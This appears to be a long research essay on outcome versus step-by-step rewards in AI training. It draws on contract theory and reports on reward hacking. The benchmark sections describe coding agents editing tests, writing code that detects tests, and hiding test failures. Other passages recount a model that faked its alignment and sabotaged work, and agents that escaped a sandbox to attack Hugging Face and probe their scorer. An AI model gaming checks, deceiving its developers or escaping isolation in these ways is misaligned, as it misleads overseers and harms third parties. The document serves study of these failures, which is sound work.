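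Commercial contracts are closer to the theory, because they can affect the company that provides the model. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that AI agents may behave as if they were maximizing money, partly because their providers do. They acknowledge that this argument partly conflates the agent with its provider, and that how strongly an AI agent responds to incentives depends on how developers trained it.

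### The developer sees the steps but may not know which are right

The third premise is the most likely of the four to hold. Nobody can list everything a model with a computer might write or run, and the earlier examples of copied fixes and altered tests show that some of these options are ways to cheat.

The fourth premise needs more qualification. A developer can record every word a model writes and every command it runs, and can restart an attempt from the middle to see what happens next. The owner of a broken machine cannot do this with a repairman. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision in a way that makes the difference clear. The learner observes the whole sequence of steps and the final result, but nobody labels the steps as correct or incorrect. In the standard contract model, the principal knows which action she wants and cannot see whether the agent took it.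 In training, the developer can often see what the model did and cannot tell whether it was right. (A model's written reasoning may also be an unreliable account of how it reached its answer, in which case part of the process is hidden after all.)

*The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) describes a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so it tells its manager there what to do, checks that he does it and pays him a salary. In Armenia it doesn't know which decisions are right, so watching how hard the manager works would not help much. Instead, it lets him decide and ties his pay to the project's profit.

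In the model behind this example, the agent can work on one of n activities. He knows how productive each one is, and the firm doesn't. Monitoring his effort costs the firm mₑ, and measuring his output costs more, m_y. He gets a small private benefit, B, from one activity, so if the firm pays him only for effort, he will work hard on whichever activity he likes. If there are two activities, and their productivities are independent and normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of σ, the better one exceeds that mean by σ/√π on average. Paying for output is the better choice if

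σ/√π > m_y − mₑ + B/2

Suppose measuring output costs 1 more than monitoring effort and B is 0.1. The firm should then monitor effort if σ is 1 and pay for output if σ is 2. With three activities, the left side rises to 3σ/(2√π), so paying for output also becomes more attractive as the number of activities grows.

Unlike Carroll's principal, Prendergast's firm knows all the options but not which is best. All three studies of sharecroppers that Prendergast surveys, and three of the five on franchising, found stronger incentives in riskier settings. His theory would explain these results, which contradict the usual theory's prediction that incentives are weaker where risk is higher. Studies of executives gave mixed results. *An Empirical Analysis of Risk, Incentives and the Delegation of Worker Authority* supports his explanation. As he predicted, the evidence that risk reduces incentive pay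 becomes stronger once the paper's statistical model accounts for how much authority workers have.

A developer who scores reasoning steps is in the same position as the company in Canada. A grader can say what every step of long division should be, but on an unsolved research problem might mark down a correct method because it is unfamiliar. An outcome reward leaves the choice of method to the model.

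Prendergast's conclusion depends on a reliable measure of output. A surgeon whose pay depends on mortality rates can improve them by avoiding risky patients. Colleagues would notice this in appendectomies but might not in experimental surgery. If uncertainty makes the measure much easier to distort, Prendergast's result can reverse, and the firm should monitor effort in the uncertain setting. Developers may face the same difficulty, since a problem too unfamiliar for a step grader may also be hard for a verifier.

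### How much data step labels save

Scoring each step can reduce the amount of data needed for training, even though it doesn't reduce payments. Suppose a task requires three correct steps, and an untrained model gets each one right a tenth of the time. Only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, so an outcome reward is zero on almost every attempt, and the model learns nothing from those attempts. A score for the first step alone would reward one attempt in ten.

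Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this advantage can be smaller than it seems if the developer already has a good set of recorded attempts. In their model, an attempt has H steps, each with its own reward, and the total lies between 0 and 1. Both kinds of data record everything the model did, but process data also include the reward for each step, while outcome data include only the total. The learner searches for the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals. For example, if two attempts differ in a single step, the difference between their totals shows how much that step matters. The learner can then fill in the missing step rewards and use any method designed for process data.

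Let N be the number of recorded attempts, |𝓡| the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ the probability that the guarantee fails. Jia and colleagues prove that the error in estimating a new strategy's average reward is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|𝓡|/δ)/N)

For a given accuracy, the amount of data this bound requires grows with the cube of the number of steps, or horizon. Outcome data are therefore no harder to learn from than process data "up to polynomial factors in horizon". A polynomial factor can still be large, since doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound on the data by eight.

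The result also depends on how well the recorded attempts cover the new strategy. This is measured by C, the largest ratio between how often the new strategy takes an action in a situation and how often the recorded attempts did. Suppose there are 20 steps with two choices at each, and the recorded attempts chose at random. A strategy that always makes the same choices follows one of about a million possible paths, so the ratio for whole paths would be about a million. But if situations differ only by step number, the strategy makes each choice at most twice as often as the recorded attempts did, so C is 2. The paper's main technical achievement is a result that depends on C instead of the ratio for whole paths.

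A language model may not benefit from it. If the situation at each step includes everything the model has written so far, the situation at the last step identifies the whole path, and C is a million again. Process data then have poor coverage too, so the comparison between the two still holds, but neither guarantee is much practical use. A useful guarantee requires that many different texts lead to essentially the same situation. The learner must also consider a set of reward functions that includes the true one.

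The theorem covers data that has already been collected. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a learner that collects its own data. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under a related coverage condition, but also proves that learning from outcomes can be exponentially less efficient than learning from step-by-step feedback. Outcome rewards can therefore be much worse than step-by-step rewards for exploration, even if they contain enough information once good data exist.

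In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims a more exact difference for a verifier, which learns to judge whether a chain of n reasoning steps reaches the right answer. Guo states that a verifier that sees only final answers needs about n/ln n times as many examples as one that sees a label for each step. That is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The claim applies when models can produce the same pattern of final answers through different reasoning. Otherwise, Guo finds no difference beyond a constant factor.

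The two claims do not conflict, and the thesis describes the results as compatible. Jia and colleagues allow a polynomial gap, and n/ln n is within that limit because it is smaller than n. They also consider a learner that chooses actions, while Guo considers one that judges finished work.

However, Guo's claimed ratio doesn't follow from the limits stated in the theorem, which are an upper limit on the error with step labels and a lower limit on the error without them. For T examples and n steps, these limits differ only by a factor of ln T/ln(T/n). With a million examples and 20 steps, that factor is about 1.3, far from the claimed 6.7. Guo also reports an experiment on mathematics problems in which step labels reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 4.8. This is evidence of a saving on one benchmark, but it doesn't establish how the saving grows with length.

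The task also affects how much an outcome reveals about the steps that led to it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on outcomes can teach a model to attend to the correctness of steps if correct steps largely determine success. The effect weakens if a model can often succeed despite bad steps or fail despite good ones.

### When step rewards leave the best strategy unchanged

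A developer may want to use step rewards to speed up learning without changing what the model ultimately learns to do. Wu and colleagues state the exact condition for this. At every point in an attempt, each action that maximizes the expected total of future step rewards must also maximize the expected outcome. Because the condition applies to totals, a single step can have a misleading score if later scores make up for it. If two actions tie for the highest expected total, the model may choose the one with the worse expected outcome.

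Suppose a model can solve a problem by either of two three-step methods. The familiar one works 80% of the time, and the unfamiliar one always works if the model completes it. After each step, a scorer estimates the chance that another, weaker model would succeed if it took over from there. The estimate is 0.5 before the first step. With the familiar method, it rises to 0.8 and stays there. With the unfamiliar method, it falls to 0.2, rises to 0.3, and reaches 1 only after the last step. The table compares a reward equal to the estimate after each step with a reward equal to the change in the estimate.

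| Method and reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, score | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Unfamiliar, score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Familiar, change in score | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Unfamiliar, change in score | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Rewarding the scores themselves teaches the model to use the worse method, because the model gets credit for a promising start three times. The better method gets the higher total if the reward is the change in score instead.

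The second reward is an example of potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. The developer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every situation. Each step then earns the potential of the new situation minus that of the old one, in addition to any outcome reward. If the potential after the final step is 0, the total for three steps is

outcome + (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (0 − Φ₂) = outcome − Φ₀

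The intermediate potentials cancel in the total reward, and Φ₀ is the same whatever the model does. The ranking of strategies therefore depends only on the outcome, however inaccurate the scorer is. A model that fools the scorer in the middle of an attempt gains reward at that step and loses the same amount later. Shaping doesn't change the solution under a KL penalty either, because it adds the same constant to the total reward for every response to a given prompt.

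In a related result, Jia and colleagues prove that a developer can use the advantage function of any strategy as a process reward without changing which strategy is best. This function measures how much an action raises the expected outcome if the AI follows that strategy afterwards. In the example, it equals the change in the score. They also show that rewarding the expected outcome itself, as in the first two rows of the table, can lead to a worse strategy.

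These guarantees are about the best strategy, which a model may not reach with limited training. Inaccurate potentials can still slow its learning or lead it to settle on a worse strategy. Shaping also preserves whichever strategy scores best on the measured outcome, so in the running example, a model that can tamper with the record of success would still get the most reward by tampering.

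## Outcome rewards in AI training and how models exploit them

Step rewards that preserve the best strategy also preserve any mistakes in the outcome reward, so a lot depends on how the developer checks outcomes. In mathematics and programming she can often leave this to a computer, which compares the answer with a stored one or runs a set of tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It scales well because nobody has to judge the attempts, as Gui (2026) notes in *Coding or Cheating?*

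### How the training works

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The algorithm makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

In a common version, the algorithm changes the model's parameters in the direction

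Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(yᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt yᵢ, r̄ is the average reward in the group, and ∇ log p(yᵢ) is the direction that makes that attempt more probable. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore look for tasks the model solves only some of the time.

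The training algorithm treats all passing attempts alike, however the model produced them. Suppose a model tries an exploit in 1% of its attempts, and the exploit always passes. Exploits make up about 2% of passing attempts if honest attempts pass half the time, but about half if honest attempts pass 1% of the time. Training is therefore most likely to reinforce exploits on hard tasks. If no honest attempt can pass a task, the model should learn nothing from it, because every attempt gets the same reward. An occasional successful exploit makes the rewards vary, so the task looks like a useful one at the edge of the model's ability.

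### Fixed rules and learned judges

When no simple rule can recognize good work, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the problems with this approach. The reward model compresses many qualities into one score, and a response can raise that score through length, flattery or a confident tone. The reward model is also unreliable on text unlike the examples it was trained on. Training pushes the first model towards responses that the reward model overrates, including these unfamiliar ones.

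A rule that compares a number with the right answer has the advantage of ignoring the rest of the response, including its tone and length. DeepSeek avoided process reward models partly because a model might exploit a learned scorer. But a fixed rule checks very little. An agent can pass without doing what the developer wanted by producing work that the verifier wrongly accepts, or by altering the verifier itself, for example by editing the tests.

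### Gaps in the measure

Incomplete tests are the simplest kind of gap. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, had coding agents write 30 pieces of software, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, which checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked the features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables and group rows in separate queries, while a hidden test would do both in one query. The hidden tests added no new requirements, and a reference program passed both sets.

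Every model came close to passing all the visible tests, but many of their programs failed hidden ones. On tasks where the reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was at most 21 percentage points. On tasks with more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points. Giving the agents more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

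Zhao and colleagues count any such difference as reward hacking, which goes too far. An honest but mediocre programmer also writes parts that don't work together, and weaker models had larger differences, as we would expect if lack of skill were the cause. But in at least one case an agent clearly exploited the tests, producing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. Whether the cause was lack of skill or an exploit, the tests remained intact and the measured outcome overstated the real value of the work.

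An outcome reward is also the same for a lucky guess as for a careful deduction, so a model can be rewarded for a right answer it reached by wrong reasoning. This does no harm when the principal is a customer who needs one number, but it harms a developer who wants a model that can solve the next problem, because the guess will not help with that.

An agent can also copy the answer if a careless setup leaves the original fix in the project's history. The copied fix works, but the developer already has it. She wants training to produce a model that can repair bugs nobody has fixed yet.

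Gui tested whether models would look for such answers when there were none to find. The 20 tasks came from three large open-source projects and were deliberately hard. Gui removed every trace of the later fixes and blocked internet access. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. More models tended to search on the harder problems.

Gui believes that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. The explanation is plausible and fits the arithmetic above, but Gui observed only finished models and had no access to their training. Gui also classified behaviour by its apparent purpose, and a model can search through a project's files for an innocent reason.

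### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Cheating is easier to identify when no honest solution can pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions. In one version of each task, a single test expected the wrong result. In another, two tests contradicted each other. The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions, to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to modify the tests. Any agent that passed had broken the instructions, so the pass rate was also the cheating rate.

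Among the eight models tested, cheating rates depended heavily on the kind of task. When one test was wrong, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of real software issues and 2.9% of short programming puzzles. On software issues with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%.

The models also cheated in different ways. When given contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which alters the measure. GPT-5 and o3 also edited tests, but they often wrote code that behaved differently when it detected a test, which exploits a gap in the measure.

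More capable models generally cheated more in Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, whereas weaker models had the larger gaps in SpecBench. These results are compatible because a low score on SpecBench's hidden tests can come from lack of skill, while passing a test that contradicts the instructions often takes skill. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on tasks that were originally easier, the opposite of what Gui found. Every task in their benchmark is impossible, so the original difficulty affects only how hard it is to find a way around the tests.

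Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested the same idea with newer models on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but also said that a task would be accepted when all tests passed. They ran each model 120 times, under varying pressure and with or without a warning that a human auditor would review its changes. They added Gemini and Kimi later, outside the preregistered analysis.

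| Model | Cheated | Clearly explained the conflict when it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

In 440 of the 467 cheating episodes, the agent left the tests alone and changed its program to satisfy the incorrect test. Its reasoning recognized the conflict in 97% of these episodes. A model's stated attitude did not reliably predict its behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected the dishonest option in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it.

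Some of this behaviour may not deserve to be called cheating, because an agent told both to follow a specification and to pass a test that contradicts it can't do both. Ozer and Nti later added a short instruction giving the specification priority and telling the agent to leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict. No model cheated in any of the 280 episodes with this instruction. This was an exploratory experiment on small tasks, but it suggests that many of the agents had resolved an ambiguity in favour of the tests. The ambiguity doesn't excuse the agents' reports, since an agent that chose the tests in good faith could still have told the user. It also doesn't explain the ImpossibleBench results on real software, where GPT-5 cheated on more than half of the tasks despite clear instructions to stop.

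### What lowered the rates

When ImpossibleBench's tests were contradictory, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on programming puzzles, but only from 66% to 54% on software issues. *Every Model Cheats*, a 2026 study of 22 models on cybersecurity challenges, found that warnings also reduced cheating, from 33.0% with ordinary instructions to 18.6% with a warning and 8.5% with a severe one. The models solved as many challenges as before, but under the severe warning, seven of them began to probe the systems running the test, which they had not done before.

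Restricting access to the tests works better against some exploits than others. When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only, agents could no longer edit them but could still exploit gaps in them. This restriction helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

Feedback had the opposite trade-off. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

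Another remedy was to let the agent stop and ask for human help. This reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A plain outcome reward gives zero both for honestly reporting that a task is impossible and for trying and failing, so trying an exploit can't earn a model less than reporting honestly.

A developer could give some reward during training for an honest report of failure. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a report earns s. If an exploit passes with probability q, reporting has the higher expected reward only if s is greater than q. Giving up then also has the higher expected reward on every task that the model would solve honestly with a probability below s. A modest reward for reporting can therefore deter unreliable exploits, but deterring an exploit that nearly always works would require a reward close to 1, and the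 model would then give up on most of the difficult work.

### What a model learns from hacking its tests

The experiments described above tested models that had already been trained. Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* examined what happens when training itself rewards exploits. The researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it about some exploits, either through invented documents or in its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew were vulnerable to exploits.

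The model learned to exploit the tests, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on their own project, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

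Three remedies worked: preventing the exploits, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. With the third, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to exploit the tests, but the misbehaviour did not spread. The researchers' explanation is that training a model to do something it has learned to treat as forbidden also makes it more likely to do other forbidden things, and that giving permission weakens this link.

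The study shows that this can happen, but not how often in normal training, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the exploits and chose tasks on which those exploits would work. Another training environment, *Countdown-Code* (2026), lets a model edit both its solution and the tests so that researchers can watch hacking emerge. Its designers consider it an open question whether hacking spreads beyond code. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) could help answer it by offering a way to build detectable exploits into tasks of any kind.

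If the effect is common, rewarding an AI model for a falsified success has consequences beyond making it more likely to falsify others, and an exploitable reward harms the developer more than the contract models imply.

### How the treatment of cheating changes a measurement

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a collection of software tasks. METR summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In METR's examples, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer, exploiting gaps in the measure without needing to alter it.

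| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard method, comes closest to measuring the value a user actually gets, because a user gains little from a solution that passes the test without solving the task. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts avoids this problem but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success treats every passed test as a solved task, as a training algorithm does whenever the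 developer fails to detect an exploit.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. It also warned that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

### What the agents sought in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent's task was to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

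METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined why. The agents had soon found a gap in the measure that let them produce the flags without completing the tasks. The scorer would have accepted these flags, but the agents had read about the test and wrongly concluded that the scorer also checked how they had obtained them. They therefore looked for ways to alter the measure by interfering with the scorer or with the records of their own actions. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, and less at stealing answers.

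Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the same investigation that the agents cited this reason most often in their own reasoning. Other agents sought solutions to particular tasks, or access and credentials that the group could share. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. When they tried to disguise what they had done, they were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer.

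OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) focuses more on agents looking for solutions online, but it also describes their concern with the scorer. It adds that none of this effort improved their scores. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. As in ImpossibleBench, the agents had little chance of passing honestly and, as OpenAI puts it, no "safe exit".

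OpenAI also found that attempts to search for hidden files and grading code became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the incident. The evidence about motives is also limited, because it comes from the agents' written reasoning and messages, and METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

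Under the running example's contracts, an agent tampers when tampering earns more than working. The agents at Hugging Face kept working when they already had what they needed to pass, because they were mistaken about the scorer. To predict how agents will exploit a reward, a developer must therefore consider both what the verifier checks and what the agents believe about it.

### Where outcome rewards work well

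Outcome rewards remain in use because models have learned a great deal from them. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for little more than correct answers and a required format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Nobody had to score its steps or show it how to reason. Prendergast's theory predicts this advantage for paying on output, because the developer doesn't need to know which method is best.

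The evidence of cheating in code also shows progress. More capable models did better on the SpecBench tests that they could not see or edit. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours even when METR counted all the cheating it detected as failure. These results don't separate the effect of outcome rewards from the effects of larger models and better data, but they would be hard to explain if models had learned only to cheat on tests.

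Outcome rewards are safest when the verifier checks everything that matters. Formal proof comes closest to this. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the previous ones. The model gets no reward for confident phrasing or for guessing the answer without a valid argument. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind trained on such proofs, solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

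Even here the measured outcome and the realized value can differ. People had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean before AlphaProof could attempt them. If a translation is wrong, a model can prove the wrong statement and the checker will accept the proof. An error in the checker could also lead it to accept an invalid proof. But a mathematician can check one translated statement far more easily than a developer can anticipate every way a large program might fail. A valid proof may also be hard to understand or of little interest, so a principal who wants insight as well as certainty still has to judge it some other way.

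## Rewarding the steps of a model's reasoning

A computer can check every line of a Lean proof, but models do most of their reasoning in ordinary language. Developers who want to reward that reasoning usually have to train another model, called a process reward model, to score it. Developers have found that a process reward model can choose well among finished solutions but still be a poor source of rewards for training.

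### Building a process reward model

The scorer learns from solutions that someone has labelled step by step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a GPT-4 version's solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, normally stopping at the first mistake. OpenAI used about 800,000 of these labels, covering 75,000 solutions, to train a model that estimates after each step the probability that the step is correct.

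A cheaper method labels steps by repeated sampling instead of using readers. The developer cuts a solution off after some step, has a model finish it many times, and uses the fraction of right answers as the step's label. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step gets 0.75. The label doesn't quite measure whether the step is correct, because the model may recover from a wrong step, which then gets a high label, or fail to use a correct but difficult one.

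*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* compares scorers on ProcessBench, which tests whether they can find the first mistake in a solution or recognize that there is none. Two of the scorers were built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The one trained on human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, and the one trained on completions scored 28.9. Their training sets also differed, so the kind of label may not explain the whole gap.

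In the paper's own method, a model writes an analysis of a solution, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that prediction, so the method uses neither kind of label. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2. A 72-billion-parameter scorer trained on completions and a stronger model's judgments reached 78.3.

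A step score is a signal of effort, however the developer obtains it. A customer who needs the right answer gains nothing from nine sound steps followed by a wrong answer, just as the principal in the running example gains nothing from a clean log. The steps are useful as evidence because a model that works through a problem properly is more likely to write steps that score well. Completion labels are closer to realized value because they estimate the chance of a right answer, but that chance depends on which model finishes the solution.

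### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on grade-school word problems and measured how often its final answer was wrong and, among the problems it answered correctly, how often people found at least one wrong step.

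In one such case, the problem was to find how many masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model's answer of 12 was correct, but its reasoning included the statement that there are two days in a day.

The table gives the main results. For each problem, the researchers generated 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a scorer. The outcome scorer learned to predict whether the final answer would be right, and the step scorer learned from human labels.

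| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then outcome scorer's rewards | Outcome scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
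| Imitation, then step scorer's rewards | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as imitating complete human solutions and needed far less labelling, but more of the reasoning behind those answers was wrong. The estimates of wrong steps are rough, partly because each comes from 200 solutions. The 19.8% estimate would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

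The outcome scorer agreed with the human step labels on 85% of steps, but with the labels it was trained on for only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step was easier than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers. By contrast, an assistant might raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

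Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and many more step labels. Their step scorer chose from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem and picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. It beat an outcome scorer and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, the step scorer got 72.9% right, the outcome scorer 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

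The two scorers had been trained on different solutions, so OpenAI also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. The large step scorer, rather than people, supplied the labels. Step labels gave better results at every training set size. The results also suggested that a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, which would explain why the DeepMind comparison found so little difference in final answers.

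OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that process supervision had a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics, meaning that the safer method also performed better. The announcement describes process supervision as directly training a model to reason in a way people endorse. But the experiment trained only the scorers. The model that wrote the solutions never received a reward from them, so their scores could not have taught it to write steps that merely looked good.

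### From ranking to training

Ranking can exploit a scorer's mistakes only to a limited extent, because choosing the best of N solutions can make any kind of solution at most N times as common. If a model writes a trick that misleads the scorer once in a million attempts, choosing among 1,860 solutions will select it less than 0.2% of the time. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update that rewards the trick makes it more likely to appear in the next round.

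When ranking solutions to the easiest problems, OpenAI's outcome scorer did slightly worse as the pool of solutions grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly. The step scorer did not get worse, but it still accepted some plausible mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The step scorer accepted a solution that counted five ways for the bags to end up the same. After Alice's move, Bob has two balls of the colour she chose, so the correct count is ten.

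DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1, its 2025 reasoning model, and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts, giving three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, since human labelling doesn't scale and automatic labelling may not be good enough. Third, a learned reward model is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still thought process reward models were useful for ranking answers.

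In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show how quickly the hacking can begin. They trained a step scorer on OpenAI's human labels and used it to train Alibaba's small Qwen models. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that point on. With this rule, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training. It had learned to write opening remarks about how to approach the problem, which scored well, and to leave out the calculations, which might be wrong.

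An invented example shows why the rule for combining scores matters. Suppose a scorer gives the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and the last step is wrong. The model could pad this solution with five safe steps, such as restating the question, each scoring 0.9. The table also includes a sound solution and a single harmless remark.

| Attempt | Step scores | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
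| Wrong last step | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.9 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| The same, padded | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and five of 0.9 | 6.4 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Sound solution | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.3 | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Harmless remark | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the reward is the sum, the padded wrong solution earns nearly three times as much as the sound one. The minimum removes any gain from padding, because a solution is then only as good as its worst step. Cheng and colleagues adopted this rule in a method called PURE. They multiply each score rᵢ by a weight and add up the results:

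weight of step i = e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

With T at 0.1, as in the paper's experiments, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. The three scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 give a weighted total of 0.202. The lowest score counts against the step that received it and every step before it, and later steps get almost no credit.

In the last row of the table, a harmless remark beats a sound solution under the minimum because every real step carries some risk of a low score. In PURE's experiments, training on the minimum stayed stable for much longer, but hacking still appeared at about update 270. The model began to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so the lack of a solution afterward could not lower the high scores it gave these openings.

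Potential-based shaping would remove the gain from both tricks, since neither padding nor a pleasant remark changes the total shaping reward.

Repetition caused another collapse, in a run that combined step scores with checked answers. The model started to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The verifier accepted them because it checked only the answer, and the scorer's training data had included no such text. Training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers gave repetitive solutions no reward, the model began to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

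### Later comparisons

The models learned a lot from step scores before the hacking began. The best saved version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on the minimum step score averaged 49.3% on the five benchmarks. Training only on checked answers gave 48.3% and took about three times as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

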